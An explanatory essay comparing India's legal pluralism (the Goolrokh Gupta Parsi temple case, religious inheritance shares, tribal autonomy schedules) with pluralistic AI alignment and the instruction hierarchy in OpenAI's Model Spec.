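# Indian legal pluralism as a model for AI systems serving users with conflicting values

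## India's constitutional system and AI users who disagree

India's constitution, in force since 1950, governs about 1.4 billion people. It guarantees rights to every individual and also lets religious, tribal and regional communities keep some rules of their own. Lawyers call this legal pluralism, meaning that different bodies of law apply to different people or places within one state. Companies that build AI assistants have a related problem, because a single model serves users who disagree about religion, family and politics. Researchers on pluralistic alignment study how to design AI systems that serve people with different values instead of following one set of values. Indian courts, legislatures and communities have argued over rules for a divided public for more than seventy-five years, and their record may help guide AI design.

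### A dispute over a fire temple

Goolrokh Gupta was born a Parsi, a member of India's small Zoroastrian community. The Gujarat High Court's judgment, on the legal database Casemine, gives the facts as she put them. She went through the Zoroastrian initiation ceremony in 1971. In 1991 she married a Hindu, Mahipal Gupta, under the Special Marriage Act of 1954, which allows marriage between people of different religions, and she continued to practise her own. The trustees of the Parsi institutions in Valsad, Gujarat, hold that a Parsi woman who marries outside the community leaves its religion. They therefore bar her from the fire temple and from the tower of silence, where Parsis hold funerals, though a Parsi man who marries outside the community keeps his access. Dilbar Valvi, another woman who had married a Hindu, could not attend all the ceremonies for her father, and when her mother died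 the trustees would not let her sit in the room with the body. Gupta feared the same would happen when her own parents died.

Gupta claimed equality and the freedom to worship. The trustees replied that they ran a private trust without state money, that Zoroastrian marriage is a sacrament between two born Parsis, and that a secular state may recognise a mixed marriage but cannot force a religious community to do so. A court cannot fully satisfy both claims. Ordering the trustees to admit her would take from the community a decision about who belongs to it, while declining would leave her with fewer rights than a Parsi man in the same kind of marriage.

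Both sides in the woman's case filed affidavits from people who knew the religion, and these people disagreed about what it requires. The High Court dismissed her petition by two judges to one. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *Parsi Excommunication*, the main ground was that a Parsi woman who marries a non-Parsi under the 1954 Act ceases to be a Parsi unless a court declares that she has kept up her religion. DNA's *Parsi woman marrying non-Parsi ceases to be Parsi* reported that Justice Kureshi, one of the three judges, called proof of the custom "hazy and at best inconsistent".

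Gupta took the case to the Supreme Court in 2012. Five years later the trust told the court that she and her sisters could attend prayers for their parents, The Wire reported. This concession applied only to her family and left the legal question open. Her case is now among 66 matters that the court has joined to its review of a ruling on women's entry to the Sabarimala temple in Kerala, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Review*. At a hearing in May 2026 the nine judges remarked that expelling Parsi women for marrying out was discriminatory on its face, according to Rediff's *Interfaith marriage no ground to excommunicate Parsi women* (2026). The remark was not a ruling, and the hearings ended on 14 May without one, as Rajput (2026) noted in *क्या परंपरा के नाम पर महिलाओं के अधिकार रुकेंगे?*. Justice B. V. Nagarathna, one of the nine, said on 25 November that the verdict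 was likely by 18 December, according to Mohanty (2026) in *Sabarimala case*.

A request to an AI assistant can produce the same conflict. Suppose a trust like the one in Valsad uses an assistant to register mourners for funerals. The trust is then a developer, meaning a business or body that builds a product on an AI company's model and sets instructions for it. The trust instructs the assistant to register men who have married non-Parsis and to turn away women who have. The AI company's rules forbid unequal treatment by sex. A woman in Gupta's position asks for a place at her father's funeral. The assistant can explain the trust's rule, add that some Parsis reject it, and offer to draft a letter to the trustees, but it must then register her or refuse. An assistant that only answers questions has more freedom than a court, because it can explain both positions without choosing between them.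 It loses most of that freedom once it acts on someone's behalf.

### Rules with and without the state behind them

The Indian state recognizes some of the country's legal plurality, either when a legislature writes separate rules for a group or when a court applies the group's own rules as law. Parsis have several such arrangements. The Indian Succession Act has a special chapter on the property of Parsis who die without a will, but that chapter does not apply to anyone who marries under the Special Marriage Act. Parsi juries decide questions in Parsi matrimonial cases. In September 2026 the Bombay High Court rejected a woman's challenge to a jury's finding on whether a ceremony in Mumbai had been a marriage (Hindustan Times, *‘Tandoorasti’ not marriage*, 2026). The jurors are Parsis, but a statute gives them their authority and a state court reviews their findings.

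Other norms operate without the state. No legislature enacted the Valsad entry rule. The trustees apply it, and it governs conduct because enough Parsis accept the trustees' authority or cannot avoid it. The boundary between such norms and state law moves when somebody sues, because a judge must then protect the norm, forbid it or decline to interfere, and declining also has consequences. Gupta's petition failed, so the trustees could go on applying their rule.

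Users also bring unofficial norms to AI systems. An AI company may write a setting for a religious school or a political magazine, which resembles officially recognized plurality. But a user's family or congregation may have firm expectations about modesty, debt or obedience to parents that no setting covers, and the user will still judge the assistant's advice by them.

### The Indian system in outline

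According to the 2011 census figures in *Pluralizing Pluralism* (Bajpai 2022), India's population was 79.8 per cent Hindu, 14.2 per cent Muslim, 2.3 per cent Christian, 1.7 per cent Sikh, 0.7 per cent Buddhist and 0.4 per cent Jain. The constitution recognises 22 languages, and followers of each religion are also divided by language, caste and tribe.

At the top of the system stand the fundamental rights, the enforceable rights in Part III of the constitution (Articles 12 to 35). The Ministry of External Affairs' *Fundamental Rights* reproduces the text. Article 13 makes void any law that conflicts with these rights, and its definition of "law" includes custom that has the force of law. Article 32 gives everyone the right to go directly to the Supreme Court to enforce them. The articles that matter most for disputes between individuals, communities and the state are these:

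| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| 14 | The State may not deny any person equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. |
| 15 | The State may not discriminate against a citizen only because of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, though it may make special provision for women, children and disadvantaged groups. |
| 17 | Untouchability, the treatment of people from certain castes as polluting, is abolished, and enforcing any disability that arises from it is a crime. |
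| 21 | No person may lose life or personal liberty except by a procedure that the law lays down. |
| 25 | All persons have freedom of conscience and may profess, practise and propagate religion; the State may still regulate secular activity connected with religion and pass laws for social reform. |
| 26 | Every religious denomination, or section of one, may manage its own affairs in matters of religion, run institutions and own property. |
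| 29 | Any section of citizens with its own language, script or culture may conserve it, and state-funded schools may not refuse a citizen only because of religion, race, caste or language. |
| 30 | Religious and linguistic minorities may set up and administer educational institutions of their choice. |
| 44 | The State "shall endeavour to secure" a uniform civil code, one law of marriage, divorce and inheritance for people of all religions. |

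Article 44 sets a single family law as a goal but gives nobody a right to it. It belongs to Part IV of the constitution, the Directive Principles of State Policy. Under Article 37, courts cannot enforce these principles, but governments have a duty to apply them when making laws.

The rights also differ in whom they bind. Articles 14 and 15(1) bind "the State", which Article 12 defines as including the governments, the legislatures and local and other authorities. The Valsad trustees therefore argued first that they were not part of the State. Article 17 forbids untouchability "in any form" and is not limited to the State, so a private person can violate it. Anyone writing rules for an AI system must similarly choose whether a rule against discrimination binds only the AI company or also each developer that uses its model.

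Community rules rank below the common rights. The best known are personal law, the family and inheritance law that applies to a person because of their religion or community. The pending Sabarimala verdict may affect personal law too. In September 2026 the Supreme Court suggested that a challenge to Muslim inheritance rules should wait for that verdict, according to Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026).

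India's constitution grants tribal and regional autonomy by place. Its Fifth and Sixth Schedules make separate arrangements for tribal areas, and some states have their own articles. Under Article 371A, in the text from the Ministry of External Affairs, an Act of Parliament on Naga religious or social practices, Naga customary law or land ownership applies in the north-eastern state of Nagaland only if the state's assembly resolves that it should. Local rule is therefore the default, and the state's assembly can change it.

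The Supreme Court makes the final decision on what all these provisions mean. It sits in panels of different sizes, and each panel must follow the decisions of earlier panels of the same size or larger. If a panel doubts a decision by another of its own size, it can only have the question referred to a larger one. Gupta's case went from three judges to five and then to nine.

### The missing words in Article 26

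Articles 25 and 26 both protect religious freedom, the first for persons and the second for denominations, and both make it subject to "public order, morality and health". Only Article 25 adds "and to the other provisions of this Part", which means the rest of the fundamental rights, including equality. On the bare text, then, the equality articles limit a believer's freedom but not a denomination's control of its religious affairs, which favors the Valsad trustees.

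The drafting history also gives them some support. The comparison in *Freedom to manage religious affairs* shows that the denominations' right had no limiting words in the 1948 draft, while the individual right already carried the full list. The framers then added only public order, morality and health to the group right. They may have left out the other limits on purpose, or they may have fixed the gap without thinking about the rest, and the two texts alone don't show which.

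The Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference* records the argument of Darius Khambata, the senior advocate who represented a Parsi woman before the nine judges. He argued that because the words "profess", "practise" and "propagate" appear only in Article 25, a denomination has a religion to practise only because its members have that right, and the limits on their right also apply to the denomination. Ranking Article 26 above individual rights would, he said, "annihilate" Article 25. When judges pressed him, Justice Amanullah observed that individuals can practise in private while a denomination represents collective belief. Justice Bagchi pointed out that Article 26 covers only institutions and religious affairs, and that the law might protect an institution's practices differently from an individual's claims.

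Khambata's argument is stronger on the provision's purpose than on its wording, because the framers had written the longer phrase one article earlier. Still, Article 26 is not free of every other right, since a temple that shut out members of the lowest castes would violate Article 17 whatever its denomination believed. The disagreement is over which other rights apply within a denomination, and whether equality between men and women is one of them. SCC Online's *Beyond Sabarimala* lists the relation between the two articles first among the issues before the nine judges.

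A rulebook for an AI system could easily have the same gap. Suppose an AI company lets users choose a religious perspective "subject to safety and to our other rules", and lets developers set house rules "subject to safety". A rule on equal treatment clearly limits users, but it is unclear whether it limits developers. The model would have to decide in each conversation, perhaps with different results. A floor is a rule that no community rule, developer setting or user instruction may override, and to work it has to say explicitly that it overrides all three.

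### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

AI researchers have sorted the possible responses to disagreement into three forms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means giving the range of reasonable answers to a contested question. Asked about car-free streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping current access. A tester would check whether it covered the positions people actually support.

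Steerable pluralism means answering from a particular perspective when asked to. If the user asked the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would reason from that priority, perhaps recommending expansion only where disabled drivers could still get through. A tester would check whether the answer was faithful to that priority, and would fail a model that only changed its tone or fell back on a stereotype of disabled people.

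Distributional pluralism means giving answers in the proportions in which a population holds them. If half the residents wanted broad expansion, 30 per cent wanted exemptions and 20 per cent wanted no change, the model, asked many times, would give those answers at about those rates. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people whose views count. The left side is the probability that the model gives the answer, and the right side is the share of people in the group who would.

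The choice of g matters a great deal for minorities. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match the overall 50 per cent. A community as small as the Parsis could drop out of a national average without changing the score.

Gupta's case also illustrates a gap in the research. Of the 70 works, 29 pursued one of the three forms and named a real population to measure against. None of these 29 tested Overton pluralism within a subgroup, which would measure whether a model covers the range of views inside a community. A model steered to "the Parsi view" could pass a test of steerable pluralism by repeating the trustees' position, even though the affidavits show that Parsis disagree about it.

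Of the three forms, personal law most resembles steerable pluralism, because the answer to a legal question depends on which community's rules apply. Distributional pluralism has no counterpart in a courtroom, since no judge would decide how often Gupta may enter the temple by the percentage of Parsis who want her there. The three forms don't settle who may steer or when steering has to stop, questions that Indian law has often addressed.

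### How a model comes to behave as it does

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An AI company first trains it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and the model picks up the patterns in that writing along with many of the writers' assumptions. The company then trains it further on examples of good answers. It also pays people to compare answers and adjusts the model to favor the kind they prefer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these annotators' judgments shape what the model learns to value, but that managers or clients often decide which values the annotators should put first. Engineers add values of their own when they choose which text is good enough to train on. Most users have little say in these decisions.

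Training on preferences can also turn a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in a model, nearly erasing the minority view. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to a question and 40 per cent prefer B. In a common version of the method, the company fits a score to each answer so that the gap between the scores reproduces the odds, here 1.5 to 1. It then trains the model to seek high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the model began with no preference between the answers, its final odds of giving A are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model keeps the 60–40 split. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives B less than 2 per cent of the time.

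An AI company can write general rules of conduct and train the model to follow them. A developer can then add written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and the user can add more. These instructions take effect at once and are easy to change, whereas amending India's constitution takes at least a two-thirds vote in each house of Parliament. Their effect is also less certain, because an instruction only makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Unless the company adds separate checks, nobody decides how a rule applies before the model answers, as a judge decides how a statute applies to the parties. A model that nearly always follows a minimum standard may break it when a request is worded in an unusual way.

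### The case for looking to India

This section assesses the claim that India's legal devices can guide the design of AI systems. These devices are common rules layered over community rules, minimum standards that both must meet, and exemptions that let a person or group depart from a rule that still binds everyone else. The claim is appealing partly because people with a great deal at stake have spent decades testing these devices and looking for gaps in them, and the failures are on record along with the successes.

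It is harder to say how much credit the law deserves. Bajpai cites a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of nearly 30,000 Indians, in which about 91 per cent said they were free to practise their religion and about 84 per cent said that respecting all religions was very important to being truly Indian. But she attributes much of the country's stability to the way religion, caste, language and tribe cut across one another, so that no single division can split everyone into two camps. An AI system cannot copy this social pattern from a constitution. She also writes that Hindu nationalists have captured state institutions and that Muslims face widespread discrimination in housing and jobs, even though the constitution's guarantees of equality have not changed.

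There are four main reasons to doubt that India's system is a good guide for AI. First, an AI company is not a state, and its users do not elect a legislature. Second, a model often cannot tell which community a user belongs to or whether the user wants that community's rules. Third, a written rule binds a model less reliably than a court order binds a trustee. Fourth, the Indian system is slow to settle some disputes, and Goolrokh Gupta has waited fourteen years for an answer from the country's highest court.

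## Dividing questions between common rules and community rules

Anyone who writes rules for a divided public has to decide which questions will have one answer for everyone and which will have answers that vary by community. In India, murder trials and loan disputes follow the same law regardless of the parties' religion, but the division of a dead man's savings usually depends on his religion. Most of this arrangement is older than the constitution. British officials, who did not share the population's religions, drew it up over about a century.

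### How family law came to stand apart

By 1772 the East India Company, a British trading company, governed Bengal and needed courts there. Under a plan written by its governor, Warren Hastings, judges were to decide suits about inheritance, marriage, caste and other religious customs by applying the law of the Quran to Muslims and the law of the shastras, Sanskrit treatises on law and conduct, to Hindus. Hardly any of the Company's judges could read these texts, so Muslim and Hindu scholars attached to the courts told them what the law was.

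Criminal and commercial law were not yet separate from religious law, as they are today. Criminal courts in Bengal continued to apply Islamic criminal law to both Hindus and Muslims. In Calcutta, community rules at first governed contracts. Under a British Act of 1781, the Supreme Court there decided contract disputes between Hindus by Hindu law and those between Muslims by Muslim law. Where only one party was Hindu or Muslim, it applied the defendant's law. A merchant who dealt with people outside his community therefore could not be sure which law governed a contract until he knew which party would sue.

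India's common codes date from the nineteenth century. The Penal Code of 1860 replaced Islamic criminal law, and the Contract Act of 1872 gave traders of every religion the same rules. (The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita replaced the Penal Code in July 2024 and also applies to everyone.) In 1855, the commissioners in London who planned these codes advised against codifying Hindu and Muslim law, reasoning that both drew their authority from religion and that a British legislature could not make a religion. After the revolt of 1857, Queen Victoria promised not to interfere with her Indian subjects' beliefs, and officials became even more cautious. The colonial government did change some family law, though. An Act of 1856 let Hindu widows remarry, and one of 1929 set minimum ages of marriage for all religions.

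Many Muslims inherited under local custom, which often excluded daughters in Punjab and elsewhere. The Muslim Personal Law (Shariat) Application Act of 1937 replaced custom with Muslim law for marriage, divorce, maintenance, inheritance without a will and several related matters. Daughters gained inheritance rights wherever custom had excluded them, but section 2 left out agricultural land, the main wealth of many rural families.

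Parliament rewrote Hindu family law after independence, in four Acts of 1955 and 1956 on marriage, succession, guardianship and adoption. Hindus could now divorce, and Hindu men could no longer take a second wife. Under the older law, a daughter generally inherited nothing from her father if he left a son, but she now took an equal share of his separate property. The Acts also cover Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, and in general anyone who is not a Muslim, Christian, Parsi or Jew. Hindu law in this sense is legislation that applies to about four-fifths of the country and was passed by a Parliament with members of all religions.

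The constitution left these separate laws in place. Article 372 keeps earlier laws in force until a legislature changes them, and both Parliament and the states may legislate on marriage, divorce, wills and succession. No article guarantees that a community's family law will stay as it is, and Article 44 sets a uniform civil code as a goal. Personal law is therefore a default that a legislature can change for a whole community. Courts can also set parts of it aside. In 2017 the Supreme Court did so with instant triple talaq, which allowed a Muslim man to divorce his wife by saying the word for divorce three times.

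### Looking for a principle

The commissioners' reason for leaving family law to each community, that it is religious, does not explain why debts, evidence and punishment came under common rules. Islamic law and the Sanskrit treatises deal with those subjects too. Islamic law forbids interest, yet Indian courts enforce interest-bearing loans between Muslims.

A better way to divide the questions is to apply common rules to dealings between strangers. People trade across communities and need to know the terms in advance, which was difficult in Calcutta because courts applied the defendant's law. Most people, however, marry and inherit within their own community. This distinction accounts well for contract and crime but less well for inheritance, because a bank or the buyer of a house also needs to know who owns a dead man's property. It also gives no guidance when people from different communities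 marry.

Political caution probably explains more of the division between common and community rules. The East India Company wanted revenue, trade and public order, and it had little to gain and much to risk by deciding how a Hindu family should divide its property. The need for common rules among strangers is a reasonable defence of the division today, but there is little sign that anyone applied it consistently at the time.

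Common rules can also depend on community rules. The offence of bigamy is part of the common criminal law, but it covers a second marriage only if that marriage is void because the first spouse is alive, and this depends on each community's personal law. A Hindu's second marriage is void for that reason. Muslim law allows a man up to four wives, so a Muslim man who marries again usually commits no offence.

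### One estate under four laws

Consider a man who dies without a will and leaves 2,880,000 rupees that he earned himself. His widow, one son and two daughters survive him, and his parents are dead. His family has paid his debts and funeral costs. None of the money is in farmland, he did not marry under the Special Marriage Act, and he lived in a state where personal law still governs succession, unlike Goa or Uttarakhand, which have common codes. In rupees, the shares are as follows:

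| The man's legal status | Widow | Son | Each daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Christian | 960,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| Muslim (Hanafi) | 360,000 | 1,260,000 | 630,000 |
| Parsi | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |

Under section 10 of the Hindu Succession Act, the widow and each child take equal shares, so a widow and three children each receive a quarter of the estate. For Christians, section 33 of the Indian Succession Act gives the widow a third, and section 37 divides the rest equally among the children.

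Hanafi law, the school that most Indian Muslims follow, takes its inheritance shares from the fourth chapter of the Quran. A widow whose husband left children receives an eighth, or 360,000. The children share the remaining 2,520,000, with a son taking twice as much as a daughter, so the son receives 1,260,000 and each of the two daughters receives 630,000. If the husband never paid the dower he promised his wife, she can collect it as a debt before the estate is divided.

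The Parsi result has matched the Hindu one only since 1991, when Parliament amended section 51 of the Indian Succession Act to give a Parsi's widow and children equal shares. Before that, a man's widow and sons each took twice a daughter's share, so this widow and son would have received 960,000 each and the daughters 480,000 each.

The widow's share varies the most, proportionally, across the four laws. She receives 960,000 under the Christian rules, more than two and a half times the 360,000 under the Hanafi ones. The son's largest share is about twice his smallest, while a daughter's share stays between 630,000 and 720,000. Hindustan Times reported that the petitioners now challenging Muslim inheritance law in the Supreme Court object that women receive smaller shares than men. Under the Hanafi rules, the son in this family does take twice his sister's share. If the parents, already married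 under Muslim law, had registered their marriage under the Special Marriage Act, the general rules of the Indian Succession Act would have applied. Each daughter would have gained only 10,000 rupees, while the widow would have gained 600,000 and the son would have lost 620,000.

### Two requests about the same money

Suppose the son asks an AI assistant, "How will this estate be divided?" The correct answer depends on his father's legal status. The assistant needs to know the father's religion, how he married, what kind of property he left and where he lived. It also needs to know whether he belonged to a Scheduled Tribe, because the Hindu Succession Act does not normally apply to those tribes and their own custom may govern. If the assistant knows none of this, it can ask, or show all four results and say what each assumes. The son's opinion of daughters' rights doesn't change the figures.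 An assistant that adjusted them to please him, or averaged the four laws, would give a wrong answer.

Now suppose the father is alive and asks, "How should I divide it?" He may want to treat his children equally, provide for his wife in old age, repay the daughter who nursed him or obey his religion, and people disagree about how much each should count. Here an assistant can use the forms of pluralism described earlier, setting out the range of reasonable answers or reasoning from a Hanafi or Christian perspective if he asks for one.

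The law still limits what the father can do, and the limits depend on his religion. A Hindu, Christian or Parsi father may leave self-acquired property by will to whomever he likes. A Muslim father may generally leave only a third of his estate by will, here 960,000 rupees, and under Hanafi law a legacy to one heir is valid only if the other heirs consent after his death. A Muslim father has more freedom to make gifts during his lifetime, provided he hands the property over. A useful answer therefore includes the law that applies to the father, and the assistant should keep it separate from the advice so that he can tell which part he is free to reject.

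OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction. By default, a model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, it should give relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, except that it should plainly call fundamental human rights violations such as slavery wrong. One example concerns the jirga, a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan that settles disputes by customary law. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings have been criticized on human rights grounds. The rejected answer recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. By analogy, a model asked about the Hanafi shares would explain them and report the objection to them without calling them just or unjust.

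The two requests also differ in how an assistant should treat its guesses about the user. A surname may suggest a religion, but it does not show how someone married. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a section on context in the latest version of the Spec, dated 29 October 2026. Under that section, a model should keep what the user told it separate from what it inferred, and should state its assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For the son's question, that means asking about his father's religion. The model should also respect the setting in which it learned something. A draft to colleagues must not reveal a pregnancy that the user once mentioned, and a letter to relatives about an estate should presumably not reveal a conversion.

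According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may request a particular perspective, but a model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. On that reading, a Muslim father who asks how to divide his money should get a range of answers unless he asks for a Muslim perspective.

### The levels of authority in the Model Spec

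OpenAI's Model Spec ranks every instruction by its source. The 2025 text has five levels. Mowshowitz (2026) compared that text with the October 2026 version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

| Level | Who writes the rule | Who may change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation, including OpenAI through a system message | A model refuses to reproduce a whole copyrighted book even if the developer allows it |
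| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | The developer, plus some defaults from OpenAI | The developer | A maths tutor gives hints although the pupil demands the solution |
| User | The user, plus some defaults from OpenAI | The user or the developer, but only explicitly | A model takes no side on a contested moral question |
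| Guideline | OpenAI | The user or the developer, explicitly or by implication | A model avoids swearing until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

A model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply to the request, from the Spec and from the messages it has received, and assign each one the level of its source. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with the wording or purpose of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake, and follow the rest. If two root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

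Quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs have no authority of their own. If the son pastes in a message from an uncle asking to put everything in the son's name, the assistant should treat it as information about what the uncle wants, not as an order.

A user can change a user-level default only if the developer hasn't already changed it. For instance, a developer may have a model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks for the model's opinion will then get that view. OpenAI allows this partly because it expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors.

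OpenAI sets few hard rules for its models. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks the broad range of developers and users needs them. Defaults cover the rest, so that people can predict what a model will do without writing instructions for every case. Tone can shift with the conversation, but truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, because otherwise a user might not notice the change. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reported that most rules were still changeable defaults in October 2026.

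Until September 2025, the highest level in the ranking was called Platform and had the same authority as System, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI then renamed it Root and placed it above System, which barred the company's own system messages from overriding the fixed rules, somewhat as a constitution limits ordinary legislation. OpenAI can still rewrite the fixed rules.

The October 2026 revision also moved the rule on controlling and disclosing side effects, such as spending money or deleting files, from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted that it may make little practical difference, given what users could already authorise. If an assistant transfers the shares of a dead man's estate instead of only calculating them, this rule would make it check before an irreversible step.

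OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a particular model may still resolve a conflict wrongly.

### Where the two lines differ

India decides whether common or community rules apply first by the subject of a dispute and then by who the parties are. Theft falls under common rules and inheritance under community rules, which vary with a person's religion and form of marriage. The Spec instead looks at how much harm a rule prevents and who gave an instruction. It has no level of authority for religious communities, but a community can influence a model by becoming a developer, as a Parsi trust might, or through users who ask for the community's perspective.

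This makes the Spec more flexible for individuals. The father can ask for a Hanafi answer, then a Christian one, and choose neither, but his heirs must take the shares the law assigns. OpenAI's test for a hard rule is also clearer than anything that guided British officials, but only OpenAI applies it. OpenAI's argument from competition is weaker for people who did not choose the product. For example, a woman whose family uses a trust's funeral service cannot easily switch to another assistant.

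The estate also shows a problem with changeable defaults. Suppose a developer runs an inheritance service for Muslims and tells its model to answer every question by Hanafi law. This is ordinary customisation for a father seeking advice, but a Christian widow who used the service would see 360,000 rupees where the law gives her 960,000. The model should warn her, because an instruction to use Hanafi law does not by itself cancel the default against misleading users. But the 2025 text places that default at user level, so a developer could override it by explicitly forbidding any mention of other laws, though this might break OpenAI's separate usage policies. A company could close this gap by requiring an assistant to name the law its figures assume, whatever the developer's instructions. The developer could still choose the perspective, and the widow would know to look elsewhere.

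A common rule can also require different things of different people, as the bigamy offence does. Mowshowitz observed that the new Spec puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of "applicable laws" in explaining the purpose of root rules. In Indian family matters, the applicable law depends on the person, so a model cannot follow even this uniform rule without knowing which law applies to whom.

### Varshney's case for context

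*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) draws on Indian ethics to argue that much of a model's conduct should depend on context. Kush Varshney, an IBM researcher who grew up Hindu in the United States, objects to AI companies treating their own values as universal. He compares this to colonial rule, which altered the beliefs of colonised peoples and pushed their moral traditions aside. He writes that "helpful" and "harmless", though they sound beyond dispute, leave open who is helped and who is protected from harm.

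His alternative uses a Hindu distinction within dharma, or right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is common to everyone and includes telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is particular to a person's role, relationships and circumstances. A soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor who values truth may lie to spare a patient a shock. Varshney wants companies to keep a model open enough for developers to tune it to their community's norms, and to draw its contextual values from the communities where it will be used. He also asks them to allow for values expressed in forms other than commands, such as stories, and to keep the methods cheap enough for those communities to use.

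The distinction resembles India's division between common and community rules, but it leaves a difficult question about which duties take precedence. In both of Varshney's examples the particular duty overrides the common one, whereas a floor of common rules would override particular duties. This difference matters most when someone's particular duty comes from birth. Varshney reports the objection that Hindu society has oppressed tribal peoples and Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable, and that treatises such as the Manusmriti are patriarchal. He replies, with other writers, that the tradition can be separated from caste and gender hierarchy. He also acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. These replies defend the tradition as a source of ideas, but a designer would still need a rule for which particular duties to refuse,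 such as the ban on untouchability in India's constitution.

Indian legal history also complicates the colonial part of Varshney's argument. He cites the view that colonial thinking expected a religion to have a single authoritative book. Hastings's plan relied on much the same expectation when it sent judges to the Quran and the shastras instead of to local practice, yet it also gave different people different rules. A foreign ruler can impose context-dependent rules as well as universal ones, so it matters who defines the contexts.

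Varshney found that the methods available when he wrote did not let one model behave differently depending on where a developer deployed it. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in 2024, and developers can now set a perspective with a written instruction, which costs far less than retraining. OpenAI says it also released two models in August 2025 that let other organisations download and adjust their weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Both changes partly provide what Varshney asked for.

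Progress on his other requests is harder to see. OpenAI collects public comments on the Spec but writes it itself. It has added worked examples, comparing the need for them to a written constitution's need for case law. Mowshowitz complains that many of the newest examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also thinks the Spec is still a set of rules for action, unlike the constitution that OpenAI's rival Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand human values well enough to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a case, and it is exploring new training methods for this.

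Varshney would probably not be satisfied with instructions to a closed model. He called the customisation OpenAI offered in 2023 superficial, because developers could adjust a model only within a moral framework the company had already trained into it. That objection still applies to OpenAI's closed models. A developer can write one sentence asking such a model for a Parsi or a Hanafi perspective, but only OpenAI can add or remove a root rule.

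## Letting regions keep their own rules

India's constitution attaches some rules to particular places, so they stop applying to someone who moves away, whereas Muslim inheritance law still applies to a Muslim who moves from Kerala to Delhi. Many of these places are home to Scheduled Tribes, the indigenous communities that the constitution lists for special protection, and many of the rules concern land. AI companies have similarly started adapting one model to each country's laws and customs. Location is usually easier to establish than religion, for a court or a model. The drawback is that a regional rule covers everyone who lives in the region, whatever they believe.

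### Which outside laws apply

The constitution's Fifth Schedule governs "Scheduled Areas", most of them in central India. According to the National Commission for Scheduled Tribes, the criteria for choosing them include a mostly tribal population and a marked economic gap. Acts of Parliament and the state legislature apply there unless the Governor, whom the central government appoints, excludes or modifies them. The Governor can also restrict sales of tribal land and regulate moneylenders.

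Tribal legislators make up about three-quarters of a Tribes Advisory Council, which advises the Governor. The Governor is free to ignore its advice, though the framers first planned a stronger body. The drafting history published with the Constitution of India's *Fifth Schedule* shows that under the 1948 draft, the Governor had to exclude an Act on marriage, inheritance, land or social customs if the council advised it. The drafting committee dropped this duty in 1949, and one member of the Constituent Assembly complained that the change made the council subservient to the Governor.

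Tribes in parts of four north-eastern states have more control. Under the Sixth Schedule of the Constitution of India, each autonomous district has a council of up to 30 members. The Governor nominates at most four of them and voters elect the rest. The council can make laws on farmland, some forests, village government, inheritance, marriage and social customs, but these laws need the Governor's assent. It can also set up village courts for disputes in which every party belongs to a local Scheduled Tribe.

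Even within the Sixth Schedule, neighbouring states have opposite rules on whether state or district council law prevails. In Assam, a state Act on one of the council's subjects has no effect in the district until the council accepts it, and the council may modify it first. In Meghalaya, a state Act overrides a conflicting council law.

Article 371G protects Mizoram from Acts of Parliament much as Article 371A protects Nagaland. Both articles cover four subjects: religious or social practices, customary law and procedure, court cases decided under customary law, and the ownership and transfer of land. The table shows the default under each arrangement.

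| Arrangement | Outside laws | If nobody acts | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Schedule | Acts of Parliament and of the state | They apply | The Governor |
| Sixth Schedule in Assam | State Acts on the council's subjects | They do not apply | The district council |
| Sixth Schedule in Meghalaya | Acts of Parliament | They apply | The President |
| Article 371A, Nagaland | Acts of Parliament on the four subjects | They do not apply | The state assembly |
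| Article 371G, Mizoram | The same, except Acts already in force there in February 1987 | They do not apply | The state assembly |
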